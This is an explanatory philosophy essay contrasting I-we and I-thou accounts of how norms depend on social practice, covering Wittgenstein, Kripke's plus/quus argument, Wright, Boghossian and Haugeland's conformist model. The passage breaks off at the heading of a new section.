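# I-thou and I-we accounts of the social basis of norms

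## What a social account of norms has to explain

I-we and I-thou accounts are two families of theory about how norms depend on what people do with one another. A norm here is a standard by which a performance counts as correct or incorrect, whether or not it is written down. Chess has norms, and so do greeting a stranger and using a word. Many philosophers think there would be no such norms if nobody treated anything as correct or incorrect, but they disagree about which social relation matters. On I-we accounts it is the relation between an individual and a community, and on I-thou accounts it is the relation between one person and another. The American philosopher Robert Brandom drew the contrast in these terms in *Making It Explicit* (1994), a book on how words get their meaning from use, and took the I-thou side. A similar issue now arises in practice, because companies train AI models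 on the judgements of many people who often disagree about what is correct.

Word use is the usual test case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the example of a speaker who follows the ordinary rule for "green" but incorrectly applies the word to a blue object. Suppose a customer calls a blue scarf green in bad light, and the shop assistant agrees. The customer is mistaken, but both people take the word to be correct, and they may go on doing so until one of them carries the scarf outside. A theory of norms has to allow for this difference between a use that is correct and one that somebody merely takes to be correct.

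Meaning itself seems to depend on a distinction between correct and incorrect use. If someone applied "table" to tables, a minute later to chairs, and then to apples, lions and the sky, with no use counting as wrong, it would be hard to maintain that she meant anything in particular by the word. Philosophers dispute whether correctness also brings a duty, so that a person who means green by "green" *ought* to use it only of green things. The argument can start from the weaker claim that if the word means green, it applies correctly to some things and incorrectly to others, and something has to account for the difference.

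### Rules and regularities

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raised the classic difficulty for the natural idea that rules determine which uses of a word are correct. On this idea, to use "green" correctly is to do what the rule for "green" prescribes. But people have to apply the rule, and they can do that well or badly.

Someone applying the rule "call a thing green if it matches this sample card" to a scarf may match the gloss instead of the hue, or may compare the two under a yellow lamp. A second rule, "compare only hue, and only in daylight", could rule out these mistakes. But people can misapply that rule too, for instance by counting dusk as daylight, so it seems to need a third. If applying a rule correctly always depended on a further rule, nobody could apply any rule correctly without first getting through an endless series of others. The same problem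 arises if the rule is in the speaker's head, because a remembered patch of colour is another sample that she has to compare things with in the right way.

Lewis Carroll had described a similar regress in logic in 1895. A reasoner accepts that p, and accepts that if p then q, but will not conclude that q until someone adds a premise licensing the step. Once that premise is added, the reasoner asks for another licensing the step from all three. However many premises are added, they cannot replace a readiness to draw the inference.

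Ordinary rules, such as those in dictionaries and traffic codes, work well enough despite the regress because their readers already know how to apply them. The regress shows only that this know-how cannot itself consist entirely of rules. Brandom calls the view that it does "regulism". He holds instead that norms explicit in rules depend on norms implicit in practice, which are standards by which people act correctly or incorrectly before anyone has put them into words.

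If norms are implicit in what people do, perhaps they are just regularities in behaviour. On this view, which Brandom calls "regularism", the norm for "green" is a regularity in how speakers use the word, and a mistake is a break in that regularity. This view is attractive because an observer could work out the norm from a record of behaviour.

Unfortunately any such record fits too many regularities. Arithmetic makes the point exactly. Suppose that someone has written 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2n gives these four numbers for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. So does the formula

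2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4),

whatever number c may be, because the second term is zero in each of the first four places. In the fifth place the formula gives 10 + 24c. If c is 0, the series continues with 10. If c is 1 it continues with 34, and if c is −1/4 it continues with 4. With a suitable c, any number at all continues the series regularly. A longer record is no help, since a hundred written terms call only for a product of a hundred factors.

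The same goes for words. A child's forty past uses of "green" may fit the regularity of applying it to green things. If no turquoise cup has turned up so far, they also fit the regularity of applying it to green things and turquoise cups. When the child then calls a turquoise cup green, she has broken one regularity and kept the other. Which of them was her norm? Her past behaviour does not settle it, and so it does not settle whether she has made a mistake. Wittgenstein's own statement of the paradox, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because one can make out any course of action to accord with the rule. One can equally make it out to conflict with the rule, and then there is neither accord nor conflict. (Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument about meaning on this passage in 1982.)

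The four numbers on the page do not supply a standard for what comes next. Most people would agree that 2n is the natural choice, but then the standard comes from the people who find it natural. The writer's dispositions do not supply a standard either. If she is disposed to write 34, she will write 34, but whether she *should* is still an open question. Planets also behave with great regularity, and when one strays from its predicted path, astronomers conclude that the prediction was wrong, not that the planet made an error.

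### Why other people come in

Norms, then, must be present in practice before anyone formulates them, yet practice must contain more than a pattern. Many philosophers have looked to assessment to explain the difference. People not only use words but also correct one another's uses, object to them, ask for reasons, laugh, or let a remark pass. When a child calls the turquoise cup "green" and a parent says "no, that's blue", the parent treats the child's use as incorrect without stating any rule for "green". Such responses sort performances into right and wrong in practice, and they do not obviously start the regress.

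Wittgenstein thought that if the only check on a speaker is how things strike her at the moment, then whatever seems right to her will be right, and the word "right" no longer distinguishes anything. An assessor other than the speaker can at least disagree with her. This is a reason to look to social practice, though I would not call it proof that nothing else could provide a check.

A speaker can reject the way she used a word yesterday, so it takes further argument to show that her later self could not be the one who assesses it.

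Bringing in an assessor also leaves much unexplained. The parent may be wrong, since the cup may really be green. And if assessing only means producing frowns and smiles in a regular way, the problem about regularities returns, because a record of past frowns fits as many patterns as a record of past words. Brandom makes this point in *Making It Explicit* against attempts to define a norm by what people reward and punish. An account of norms also has to explain how people can punish the wrong thing.

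### Status and attitude

A normative status is what someone is in fact committed or entitled to. A normative attitude is taking or treating someone as committed or entitled, or a performance as correct. The customer who says "this scarf is green" has the status of being committed to its being coloured and not blue all over. Whether she also has the status of being entitled to the claim depends on such things as the light she saw the scarf in. The assistant who accepts her word, and would repeat it to the next customer, has a normative attitude.

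Normative statuses can extend beyond people's attitudes about them. Brandom describes the general case in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts* (2000). Someone committed to bringing about one thing is also committed to whatever is in fact necessary for it, whether or not she realises it. For example, if someone has promised to be in Edinburgh by noon and the only train that arrives in time leaves at seven, she is committed to catching that train even if she has never looked at the timetable.

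But on Brandom's view, statuses would not exist without attitudes. Before creatures began to treat one another as committed or entitled, there were no commitments or entitlements. He contrasts this with the mass of the universe, which does not depend on how anyone treats anyone. One of his examples is the expectation that bank employees wear neckties. If employees really are under such a commitment, that fact depends on a practice, on what they took on when they accepted the job or on what customers hold them to.

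A social account of norms therefore has to maintain both that statuses depend on attitudes and that a person's status may differ from what she, or somebody else, takes it to be. These claims are in tension. If the account drops the first claim, norms become something people merely find, with no social basis. If it drops the second, the customer and the assistant cannot be wrong about the scarf as long as they agree. Much of the disagreement between I-we and I-thou accounts is about how to keep both claims.

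### The two structures

An I-we account explains correctness by contrasting the judgement of a single speaker, the "I", with that of the group whose language she speaks, the "we". Her use of "green" is correct if it agrees with the group's use, or if the group would accept it; otherwise it is a mistake. The difference between attitude and status then becomes the difference between what one member thinks and what the community as a whole does or decides. The best-known example is Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, on which members of a speech community may say that someone means green by "green" when they observe, in enough cases, that her use agrees with theirs.

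An I-thou account explains correctness by the relation between one person who assesses and another who is assessed. Brandom's basic unit is a speaker and an audience that keeps score on her by tracking what she is committed and entitled to. Everyone in the practice both attributes commitments, by taking others to have them, and acknowledges commitments, by taking them on as their own. Within each person's view of the others, the difference between status and attitude is the difference between what a speaker takes herself to be committed to and what her assessor takes her to be really committed to. No standpoint, including the group's, has authority in advance. According to *Brandom's Challenges*, the label "I-thou" mainly marks the rejection of accounts that explain the social by appeal to a wider community to which the speaker belongs.

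The phrase "I-thou" may mislead readers who know it from *I and Thou* (1923), in which the religious philosopher Martin Buber describes an encounter where one person meets another with their whole being. Jeremy Wanderer explains in *An I without a You?* that Brandom uses "I" and "thou" as labels for two perspectives, "I" for acknowledging a commitment and "thou" for attributing one. Wanderer adds that people could occupy both perspectives in a language that had no words for "I" or "you". Brandom grants that his book makes no use of face-to-face exchange aimed at mutual understanding. In his sense, two strangers who dislike each other stand in an I-thou relation if each keeps careful track of what the other has said.

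### Five people and a remark

Suppose five people who speak the language well read the same remark, and none of them misreads the words. Three judge that it is an insult and two judge that it is not. I-thou and I-we accounts both have to explain what could make any of them right.

A written definition may not settle whether the remark is an insult. All five could accept that an insult is a remark that demeans the person it is about, and still split three to two over whether this one demeans anyone. Their past behaviour may not settle it either, because even if they had agreed about the last hundred remarks, their answers would fit both a standard on which the new remark is an insult and one on which it is not.

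If the two who said no think the other three have made a mistake, then the five don't see themselves as only reporting reactions. One person can say "it stung me" and another "it didn't sting me" without contradiction, but they do contradict each other if one says "it is an insult" and the other says "it is not an insult". For some remarks, it may still be true that nobody is right and each person is only reporting a reaction.

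On an I-we account, the community that uses the word "insult" settles the question. The three are right if their judgement agrees with the community's, and a vote among five people is at most evidence of what the community judges. An I-thou account starts with five people who each assess the other four. Each of them thinks that those who disagree with her have misapplied the word, and counting the votes doesn't add another standpoint from which to settle who is right. If one of the three changed her mind, the majority would switch sides even though the remark had stayed the same.

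## Kripke and Wright: correctness as agreement with the community

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) did much to popularize the idea that a community settles how to use a word. Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, presented Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and did not endorse it, though philosophers often call the position his. He rejected the common summary of the position as the view that whatever the community calls correct is correct. The British philosopher Crispin Wright had come much closer to that view in *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980).

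### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (Everyone has some such limit, though usually a higher one.) Someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125, and a sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. The sceptic grants that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. What he disputes is that she used to mean addition by "plus". Perhaps she meant quaddition, or "quus", which Kripke defines as follows:

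x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Plus and quus give the same result for every problem she has met so far. If she meant quus, she has to answer 5 to go on using the word as she did before.

The sceptic agrees that this hypothesis is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it the case that she meant plus and not quus. That fact must also show why she *ought* to answer 125, not merely that she will.

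The sceptic allows the speaker perfect recall of everything she has ever done, said or thought, so her memory is not at issue. As Wright (1984) describes the strategy in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, the sceptic identifies where a fact about what she meant would have to be and imagines a perfect search there. If the searcher still cannot justify any claim about what she meant, then there was no such fact.

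Her past answers, like the series 2, 4, 6, 8, fit more than one rule, so she may look among her past thoughts for one general enough to cover new cases. Wright uses a colour word to show why this fails. In his example, "grue" applies to green things until some future New Year's Day, and to blue things from then on. A man who has always called green things "green" may have meant grue, since his past use fits both meanings. He remembers once thinking that he did not mean anything that would go on applying to an object only if the object changed colour. A green door would have to turn blue on New Year's Day to stay grue, so this thought excludes grue, but only if he meant colour by "colour". He may have meant "schmolor", which stands to grue as colour stands to green, and a door that stays grue keeps the same schmolor. Any other general thought would raise the same question about its own terms.

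Dispositions look more promising because they extend to problems the woman has never met. Before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, it was already true that she would answer 125. Kripke objects first that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Her dispositions therefore fit both plus and a function that differs from plus only for numbers of that size.

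Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the debate that Kripke started, finds this objection weak. One possible reply is that she would give the sum if she lived long enough and had a large enough brain. Kripke asks how anyone could know what a person with extra brain matter would do. But scientists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if real molecules met the ideal conditions. Some idealisations are not legitimate, though. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but nobody credits tortoises with that ability. Nobody has a systematic account of which idealisations are legitimate, so Boghossian leaves the matter open and puts the burden of proof on Kripke.

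Kripke's other objection, that people are disposed to make mistakes, is harder to meet. If the woman tends to forget to carry when she is tired, she is sometimes disposed to answer 115 to 68 + 57. A theory on which she means whatever function she is disposed to compute would imply that 115 is then correct, and that she is computing some other function without error. The theory can't simply exclude her slips, because identifying them requires already knowing which function she meant.

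If nothing about her past settles what she meant, then nothing about her present settles what she means now, because the present will soon be past and searching it then would turn up nothing more. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about an individual makes it true that she means plus, or anything else. This is an argument by elimination, so it works only if the list of candidate facts is complete. Kripke considers the suggestion that meaning something is a state of its own kind, which can't be explained in terms of behaviour or experience, but he dismisses it as mysterious. Boghossian defends a view of this sort.

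### What people may assert

A "straight" solution to the paradox would identify the missing fact. Kripke's Wittgenstein instead offers a "sceptical solution", in which he concedes that there is no such fact and tries to show that talk of meaning is still legitimate. He gives up the idea that a sentence gets its meaning from its truth conditions, the conditions that would make it true. In place of truth conditions, Kripke asks under what conditions people may appropriately assert the sentence, and how the practice of asserting it under those conditions is useful to them.

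The answer to the first question gives the sentence's assertibility conditions. Miller (2020), in *What is the Sceptical Solution?*, warns against treating these conditions as evidence for a hidden fact. A wet pavement entitles someone to say that it is raining because rain makes pavements wet. The teacher is likewise entitled to say that a pupil means addition when the pupil gives good answers, but on Kripke's account those answers are not evidence of a further fact that the pupil means it.

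Miller explains why other people matter by imagining Jones, who has been alone all his life. Jones may assert "125 is the correct answer" when he is confidently inclined to answer 125, and he may assert "125 seems to me to be the correct answer" in exactly the same circumstances. His use of the two sentences therefore doesn't distinguish what is right from what seems right to him. In a community, he may be entitled to assert one but not the other. How things seem to Jones still depends on his own confidence, but whether people may call 125 correct depends on what the others are confidently inclined to answer.

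Kripke's example is a child learning to add. For small numbers, the child has to give the right answer nearly every time, and if he insists that 2 + 3 is 7, the teacher will say that he isn't adding. For larger numbers, she tolerates mistakes that someone trying to add would make. She might blame a forgotten carry if he answers 115 for 68 + 57, but an answer of 5 would make her wonder what he was doing. By the "right" answer, Kripke here means the one the teacher would give herself, and she doesn't look into the child's mind to see whether he has grasped addition.

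Once the child passes, other people rely on him. Someone who asks a grocer for five apples expects him to count as she does, without having a theory about what he means by "five". Miller remarks that one should be careful about lending money to a man who means quus by "plus". If he borrowed 68 pounds and then 57, he would think he owed 5.

In a passage that Boghossian quotes, Kripke imagines Smith judging whether Jones uses "plus" for addition. If Jones's answers keep differing from the ones Smith would give, Smith will conclude that he does not. Even if Jones once did, his recent answers entitle Smith to say that he has lapsed. Others will then stop relying on Jones's sums, and if he is strange enough in enough other ways, they will not be able to communicate with him at all. Smith and the others do all this without finding a fact about Jones that he failed to live up to.

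Still, a person who diverges may do so consistently, and the others may want to say what he means. The philosopher Barry Stroud raised a related difficulty. If Jones uses both "+" and "×" as everyone else does, he agrees with them equally on each, so agreement alone does not explain why they may say that he means plus by "+" rather than times. Miller answers that the comparison has to be more specific. Jones means plus if he answers as the others do when they are disposed to say "'+' means addition". They then answer 125 to 68 + 57, whereas they would answer 3,876 if they were disposed to say "'+' means times". They can likewise say that Jones means quus if he answers as they would if they were disposed to say "'+' means quaddition". So Kripke's account does not require all the members of a community to mean the same thing by the same word.

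In these examples, one person compares another's answers with her own. The teacher marks the child's work without consulting the community. The wider group matters because almost any competent adult could take her place and would mark the work in almost the same way. In this respect, Kripke's cases look more like the I-thou picture than his reputation suggests.

Boghossian doubts that agreement is even the basic condition. If Smith is drunk, or has good reason to think he has become unreliable at arithmetic, it would be absurd for him to insist that Jones agree with him. So Smith should require agreement only where he has added reliably. But then his own answers no longer matter, and the condition he really accepts is that Jones has given the correct sum in most cases so far, which concerns only Jones. Boghossian adds that describing the conditions people actually accept could show at most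 that *our* language depends on a community, not that every possible language does.

The second point seems right, and it limits what the sceptical solution can prove. The first is less secure, because Smith can apply the condition that Jones "has given the sum" only by working out or looking up the sum, so he still relies on his own answers or somebody else's. If he distrusts his own arithmetic, he will ask another person or use a calculator that other people trust.

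### How far agreement settles what is correct

Kripke denies that the right answer to 68 + 57 is, by definition, the answer that nearly everyone would give (p. 111, quoted by Miller). Such a theory would give truth conditions for claims about meaning, and so would be a straight solution. Kripke calls it "a social, or community-wide, version of the dispositional theory", open to at least some of the same criticisms as the original. The human race, too, will perform only finitely many additions, and if nearly everyone made the same mistake in some long sum, their answer would be correct under the theory. The sceptic could also ask what makes it the case that all these people have been adding and not quadding, and perfect recall of their shared history would help them answer no more than it helped the woman.

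On the next page Kripke makes the weaker claim that if everyone agrees on an answer, nobody will feel justified in calling it wrong. He presents this as a platitude about what people are in a position to say. He observes only that people work out new sums without checking with the community, that they feel entitled to correct somebody who deviates, and that such deviation is rare. He offers no theory of what makes one response to a new problem correct.

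On Kripke's account, agreement settles whether people may *call* an answer correct and whether they may count someone as adding. It does not settle what 68 and 57 add up to, since the sceptical argument does not affect mathematical facts, and it does not supply the missing fact about what anyone means. Miller therefore thinks that Donald Davidson and others misread Kripke as holding that shared conventions determine what each speaker means. If Miller is right, Kripke is an awkward example of an I-we account, because he uses the contrast between individual and community to explain when people treat a use as correct, and refuses to define correctness by it.

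The account also relies on agreement being common, as it is in arithmetic. The five people who split three to two over a remark may each count as meaning insult by "insult", because they agree about many other remarks. But none of them can appeal to what everyone is confidently inclined to say about this one. If the whole community is split, Kripke's account does not determine who is right.

### Wright's stronger claim

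Wright's 1980 book goes further. Wright's Wittgenstein holds that no pattern of correct use exists independently of our ratification, meaning our coming to accept particular uses as correct. He thus denies that meaning is objective in the way most people assume. Most people would say, for example, that the meaning of "plus" already determines the sum of two forty-digit numbers that nobody has ever added. On Wright's reading, when people reach a new case like this, there is no existing pattern for their verdict to match or miss.

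Looking back in 1984, Wright described the argument as starting with a single speaker, who cannot give his words objective meaning. Among people who share a practice, a "thinner" kind of correctness is possible, since an individual may be out of step with the others, but the community cannot give its words objective meaning either. Although the individual has to answer to communal assent, "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet", in words Boghossian quotes from the 1980 book.

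This is better read as saying that "right" and "wrong" apply only to what individual members do than as saying that the community is always right, since a community with no standard to meet does not meet one. On either reading, it could not turn out that everyone had been misapplying "green". John McDowell objected that this loses the idea of things being a certain way whatever anyone thinks, and Brandom objected that it treats a community as if it were a person who could give or refuse assent.

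Kripke and Wright differ over cases where everyone in the community agrees on an answer. Kripke claims only that no member would then feel justified in calling the answer wrong. Wright held in 1980 that in such cases there is nothing the answer could be wrong about. He had long thought that the two interpretations more or less coincided, until he read Kripke's book carefully. He still thought his framework fruitful but wanted to change its emphasis in two ways. His arguments, he thought, had relied too heavily on anti-realist premises, which tie what is true to what people could establish, and which Kripke's sceptical argument does not require. He also wanted to put more weight on the claim that the community and the solitary speaker are ultimately not in the same predicament. In 1989 Boghossian remarked that Wright seemed to have given up the earlier view.

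### A cow on a dark night

Boghossian mainly criticizes Wright's 1980 position, which he treats as an attempt to rescue the dispositional theory. Each speaker has some dispositions to use "horse" correctly and others to use it incorrectly, and a theory has to pick out the correct ones without appealing to meaning. The communitarian proposes that the correct dispositions are those that agree with the community's actual dispositions.

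But on a sufficiently dark night, a speaker may be disposed to call a horsey-looking cow a horse, which is a mistake. Other people's eyesight is much like his, so Boghossian asks what would prevent 17,000 people just like him from making the same mistake. The community would then share the disposition, and a theory that defines correctness as agreement with the community could not count it as a mistake. The theory would imply that "horse" means *horse or cow*. The same problem affects nearly every word, since countless things could be mistaken for what the word refers to.

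Comparing answers catches errors peculiar to one person, such as a forgotten carry, but not errors that people share because of a common cause. The customer and the shop assistant made the same mistake about the blue scarf because they both looked at it in bad light, and having more people look at it in that light would only have produced more agreement.

Suppose a communitarian counts only the verdicts that people give in daylight and from close up. The conditions then determine which verdicts are correct, and, as Boghossian points out, there is no longer any obvious reason to bring in a community, since one might as well consider an individual's verdicts under the same conditions. Replying that everyone would take the word back next morning is not enough. The villagers are disposed to say "horse" at night and "cow" in the morning, and the theory still has to explain why the morning verdict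 counts for more.

Boghossian denies that appealing to many people's dispositions instead of one person's is enough to separate correct uses from incorrect ones. He grants that when people agree without colluding, their agreement usually gives some reason to accept what they say. Nor does his case rest on the difference between agreement and truth, since a communitarian can admit the difference and maintain that agreement is the best substitute available.

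The best reply is to return to Kripke's disclaimer and stop claiming that agreement makes a use correct. On the dark night, all the villagers call a cow a "horse", and nobody is in a position to object. The next morning they see that it is a cow and say that they were wrong. The sceptical solution describes when they may say each of these things. It does not identify the meaning of "horse" with their dispositions, so it does not imply that "horse" means horse or cow.

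This reply depends on the sceptical solution being coherent, which Boghossian and Wright both doubt. Boghossian argues that whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about which sentences are true. But someone who says that talk of meaning is meaningful yet states no facts must take truth to be a real property that some meaningful statements are not even candidates for. And whether a sentence has a real property ought to be a matter of fact.

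Miller suggests that the sceptical solution is best understood as a form of quasi-realism. Quasi-realists explain a practice without appeal to special facts, then try to justify speaking of truth within it in the ordinary way. If this works, the villagers can say that the animal was a cow all along and that "horse" was never true of it. But their agreement cannot explain the mistake, because they agreed just as fully when they made it.

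## Haugeland: norms as patterns in a group that conforms

Kripke's teacher and Wright's community can already talk and call an answer right or wrong. In *Heidegger on Being a Person* (1982), the American philosopher John Haugeland tried to explain norms among creatures that need not be able to talk or reason. In his model, a group settles what is correct without ever giving a verdict. The paper is an unorthodox reading of Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), but the model does not depend on whether that reading is correct.

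### Imitation and censure

Haugeland imagines a community of versatile creatures that are conformists by nature. They copy their neighbours and censure those that act differently, perhaps with a bite or a shove. To do this, they must be able to notice differences in behaviour and change one another's dispositions more or less permanently, as punishment can.

Over time their dispositions become more alike. Haugeland compares this to grazing animals gathering. If the animals tend to move towards one another, they will form herds with only the odd stray between them, but this tendency does not determine how many herds form, how big they are or where they graze. Conformism likewise produces clusters of similar dispositions, while other factors, including chance, determine how many clusters there are, how tight they are and which behaviour each involves. Haugeland calls these clusters norms. A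 norm can outlast the creatures that currently follow it, because the young learn to conform.

On this view, censure makes a cluster more than a regularity. A creature that leaves the cluster gets bitten, which helps keep the cluster together. Haugeland illustrates the difference with tools. An ape can use a stick to get bananas, cleverly or clumsily, but it cannot misuse the stick. Someone who carves graffiti into a subway wall with a screwdriver misuses it, however well the carving turns out, because screwdrivers are not for carving graffiti.

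A norm of this kind need not benefit anyone. Haugeland contrasts it with a convention as the philosopher David Lewis defined it in 1969. A convention in Lewis's sense persists because each person has reason to follow it as long as the others do. Driving on the left, for example, persists partly because a driver who kept right would soon crash. Haugeland's creatures do not conform out of self-interest, so they would keep up a greeting even if it were painful.

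Norms also depend on one another. Suppose people played chess without written rules, doing what one does and correcting anyone who did otherwise. One norm is that the king moves a single square in any direction, and another is that a player must protect the king from attack. The players can follow either norm only if they all treat the same piece as the king. So a conforming community sorts circumstances as well as actions, and to be a king is to have a certain role in many norms at once. This does not solve the problem about regularities, which also arises for censure.

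The creatures in Haugeland's model need only do a certain thing regularly and put pressure on those who threaten not to. *Normativity and Community*, a book chapter defending the view that norms can exist only within communities, adopts a much more demanding account of social rules from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. On Gilbert's account, members of a group must also regard failure to comply as a fault, believe that they have a claim on one another's compliance, feel bound by the rule, and use words such as "ought".

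The chapter also denies that conditioned behaviour can be rule-following, because people can break rules deliberately. Haugeland has a partial answer. Each of his creatures is disposed to do A in circumstances C and separately disposed to censure failures to do so, so it may fail to do A and then censure its own failure. It is then more than a conditioned animal, though it still has not *decided* to break a rule. To explain deliberate rule-breaking, Haugeland would probably appeal to language, which he thinks lets people judge their dispositions without first acting on them.

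### Six creatures and a bow

The following illustration, which is not Haugeland's, uses averaging in place of copying and biting. Six creatures greet one another by bowing, for 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 seconds. In each round, every creature changes the length of its bow to the average of all the bows within its reach, including its own. A creature with a reach of 3 averages the bows that differ from its own by 3 seconds or less.

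The creatures that bow for 0, 1 and 2 seconds then affect only one another, and the same is true of those that bow for 8, 9 and 10 seconds. After one round, the first three each bow for (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 second and the others for (8 + 9 + 10)/3 = 9 seconds. These lengths are too different for the two groups to affect each other, so no creature changes its bow again, and there are two norms.

With a reach of 10, every creature affects every other. After one round they all bow for

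(0 + 1 + 2 + 8 + 9 + 10)/6 = 5 seconds,

although none of them did so before. Now there is one norm. (A reach of 6 is enough to produce it, more slowly, because the creatures at 2 and 8 then affect each other and draw the rest in.)

One extra creature can have the same effect. If the reach is again 3, but a seventh creature starts by bowing for 5 seconds, it affects the creatures that bow for 2 and 8 seconds, and they affect the others. After eight rounds, all seven bow for 5 seconds. The creatures did not vote on this, and if they had voted at the start, only one would have supported a 5-second bow.

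So the number of norms depends on who answers to whom, which Haugeland takes as given by speaking of "a community" from the outset. An observer could describe the creatures at 1 and 9 as two communities with one norm each or as one community with two norms, and their conformism does not determine which description is better.

The same goes for the five people who split three to two over whether a remark is an insult. If they are conformists who are still influencing one another, there may not yet be a norm for such remarks. If they belong to two settled clusters, there are two norms, and each person has judged correctly by one of them. Outnumbering the two does not make the three right in either case.

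### Two creatures or the whole group

It is hard to say whether this is an I-we account. Nobody in the model speaks for the group. If a creature bows too briefly, a particular neighbour bites it, and Brandom notes in *Making It Explicit* that each act of censure involves two creatures. He discusses Haugeland separately from theorists who appeal to the assessments of a whole community. Haugeland's creatures also resemble Brandom's scorekeepers because each both assesses and is open to assessment. In Haugeland's words, every normal conformist is a "unit of accountability" and also a "censorious guardian of the tradition".

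But the group's pattern, not the two creatures, settles which of them is right. Suppose the norm is to bow for 9 seconds, and a stray that bows for 5 bites a neighbour for bowing for 9. The stray's bite departs from the pattern, as its bow does, because the creatures' dispositions to censure cluster along with their dispositions to bow. So the neighbour's bow is correct and the stray's bite is improper. On an I-thou account, the pattern would not settle in advance that the stray was wrong.

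For this reason the 1982 model is better classed as an I-we account, though an unusual one. It builds the group out of encounters between individuals, but an I-we account can do that. *Normativity and Community* defends a strong communitarian position, on which someone can follow a rule only as a participating member of a group in which others follow it, and still insists that groups consist of interacting individuals. It warns against thinking of a group as a very large person. Brandom found this mistake in Wright, but Haugeland avoids it because a cluster of dispositions does not assent to anything.

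Even what counts as an individual depends on how censure works. Haugeland imagines conformists that are physically like beehives, with individual bees as their parts. If a bee visits a forbidden flower, the other hives sting her sisters, and the hives are built so that this suppresses whatever any of the stung hive's bees were conspicuously doing. The hive learns from its mistake, so the member of the community is the hive, not the bee. Haugeland compares this with spanking a child's bottom for what the child's fingers stole. The "I" in an I-we account therefore need not be a single organism, as long as others can hold it to account and it changes its behavior as a result.

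### Propriety and truth

Haugeland returned to social accounts in *The Intentionality All-Stars* (1990), which assigns theories of intentionality (the capacity of thoughts and words to be about things) to positions on a baseball field. Beasley's *Pragmatism About Content Through Pluralism About Intentionality* cites the essay for the idea that "original" intentionality, from which other things derive theirs, is found in social practices. On this view, the word "horse" is about horses because of what a community does with it. The view therefore faces the same problem of the villagers who all take a cow for a horse.

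One response is that a community doesn't have to be able to make such a mistake. Donna Summerfield, whom *Normativity and Community* quotes with approval, thinks it is enough that each individual can be wrong. The 1982 model meets this requirement, since any creature can fail to conform to the cluster, although the cluster itself can't.

By 1998 Haugeland thought this was not enough. In *Truth and Rule-Following*, he wrote that an account of objectivity has a "fatal flaw" if it cannot make sense of everyone being consistently wrong about something. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical essay on the book containing that paper, quotes the argument at length. Haugeland still accepted a social account of what he called instituted phenomena, such as greetings and dance steps. If everyone took a different greeting to be the proper one, it would be. So when all six creatures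 bow for 5 seconds, there is nothing for them to be collectively wrong about.

A villager who calls a cow a "horse" on a dark night has spoken properly, since his neighbours would say the same, but what he said is false. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, summarises Haugeland's complaint that social accounts cannot accommodate this distinction between social propriety and truth.

Haugeland thought that biological accounts had a similar fault. He imagined a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. If a healthy bird in good light rejects a rare harmless one, it is doing what normal birds do in normal conditions, so he saw no grounds for saying that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one. Toribio disagrees. Avoiding yellow butterflies is supposed to help the bird feed safely, so something has gone wrong if it goes hungry, even though the bird is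 not to blame in the way a person who could give reasons might be. A village has gone wrong in the same way if people die from eating mushrooms that its shared norm counts as edible. But the creatures Haugeland described in 1982 could not treat the deaths as evidence against the norm, so the survivors would go on conforming to it.

### How objects can count against a practice

To explain how a whole community can find out that it was wrong, Haugeland distinguished two kinds of skill. Mundane skills are abilities to recognise and deal with things, such as telling a rook from a bishop and moving it. Constitutive skills are abilities to tell whether things accord with the standards that make them what they are, such as telling whether a rook can make a particular move. He held that any test requires at least two uses of mundane skills and one of a constitutive skill.

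*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* uses the example of a cow that looks like a deer from far away. The villagers' cow is a similar example. They find a horse at night and a cow in the morning, and their mundane skills alone don't put these findings in conflict, because the animal might have changed. But if the villagers also hold that horses do not turn into cows, at least one finding must be wrong. If the animal also moos, has horns and gives milk, these findings fit the morning finding, and together they outweigh the night finding.

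Unlike the theory that defined correctness by shared dispositions, this explains why the morning verdict counts for more. The majority here is made up of findings, not people, so one villager who milked the cow could show that the whole village had been wrong. Haugeland describes the phenomena as "locking arms" against a mistaken skill.

The test works only if the villagers are committed to the standard. If they responded to every clash between findings by giving up the belief that horses do not turn into cows, nothing would ever count as a mistake. Haugeland's conformists hold one another to a greeting, but Crowell reports in *Commitment* that Haugeland denies the villagers' kind of commitment is a "communal status" and calls it a "resilient and resolute first-person stance". This later view is hard to count as either I-we or I-thou, since what matters most in it is a person's stance towards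 the things she is trying to understand.

Whether everyone could be wrong about the disputed remark depends on what kind of thing an insult is. If insults are like greetings, a remark that everybody treats as an insult is one. If a remark has to actually demean someone, for example by leading others to treat him worse, then people could all agree about it and later find out they were wrong. People may well use "insult" in both ways, and two people who disagree about the remark may also disagree about what an insult is.

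The later view still leaves one kind of communal error unexplained. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland lets people be wrong in applying their standards but never in the standards themselves. He says that to change a constitutive skill is "to change the game itself". This is plausible for chess, because people who let rooks move diagonally would not have discovered anything about rooks, but it is less plausible for cats. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, everyone takes cats to be animals until it turns out that they have always been robots. Most people would probably say that everyone had been wrong about cats. On Haugeland's view, it seems they would have to say there had never been any cats.

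Haugeland can reply that objects still play a part, since the robots, not a decision by the community, make the old standards unworkable. The conformists of 1982 could not have learned even that much. But finding that a standard does not work is different from finding that it was false, and the essay argues that people trying to understand the world should be able to make both discoveries.

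## Four difficulties with the idea of a community's verdict

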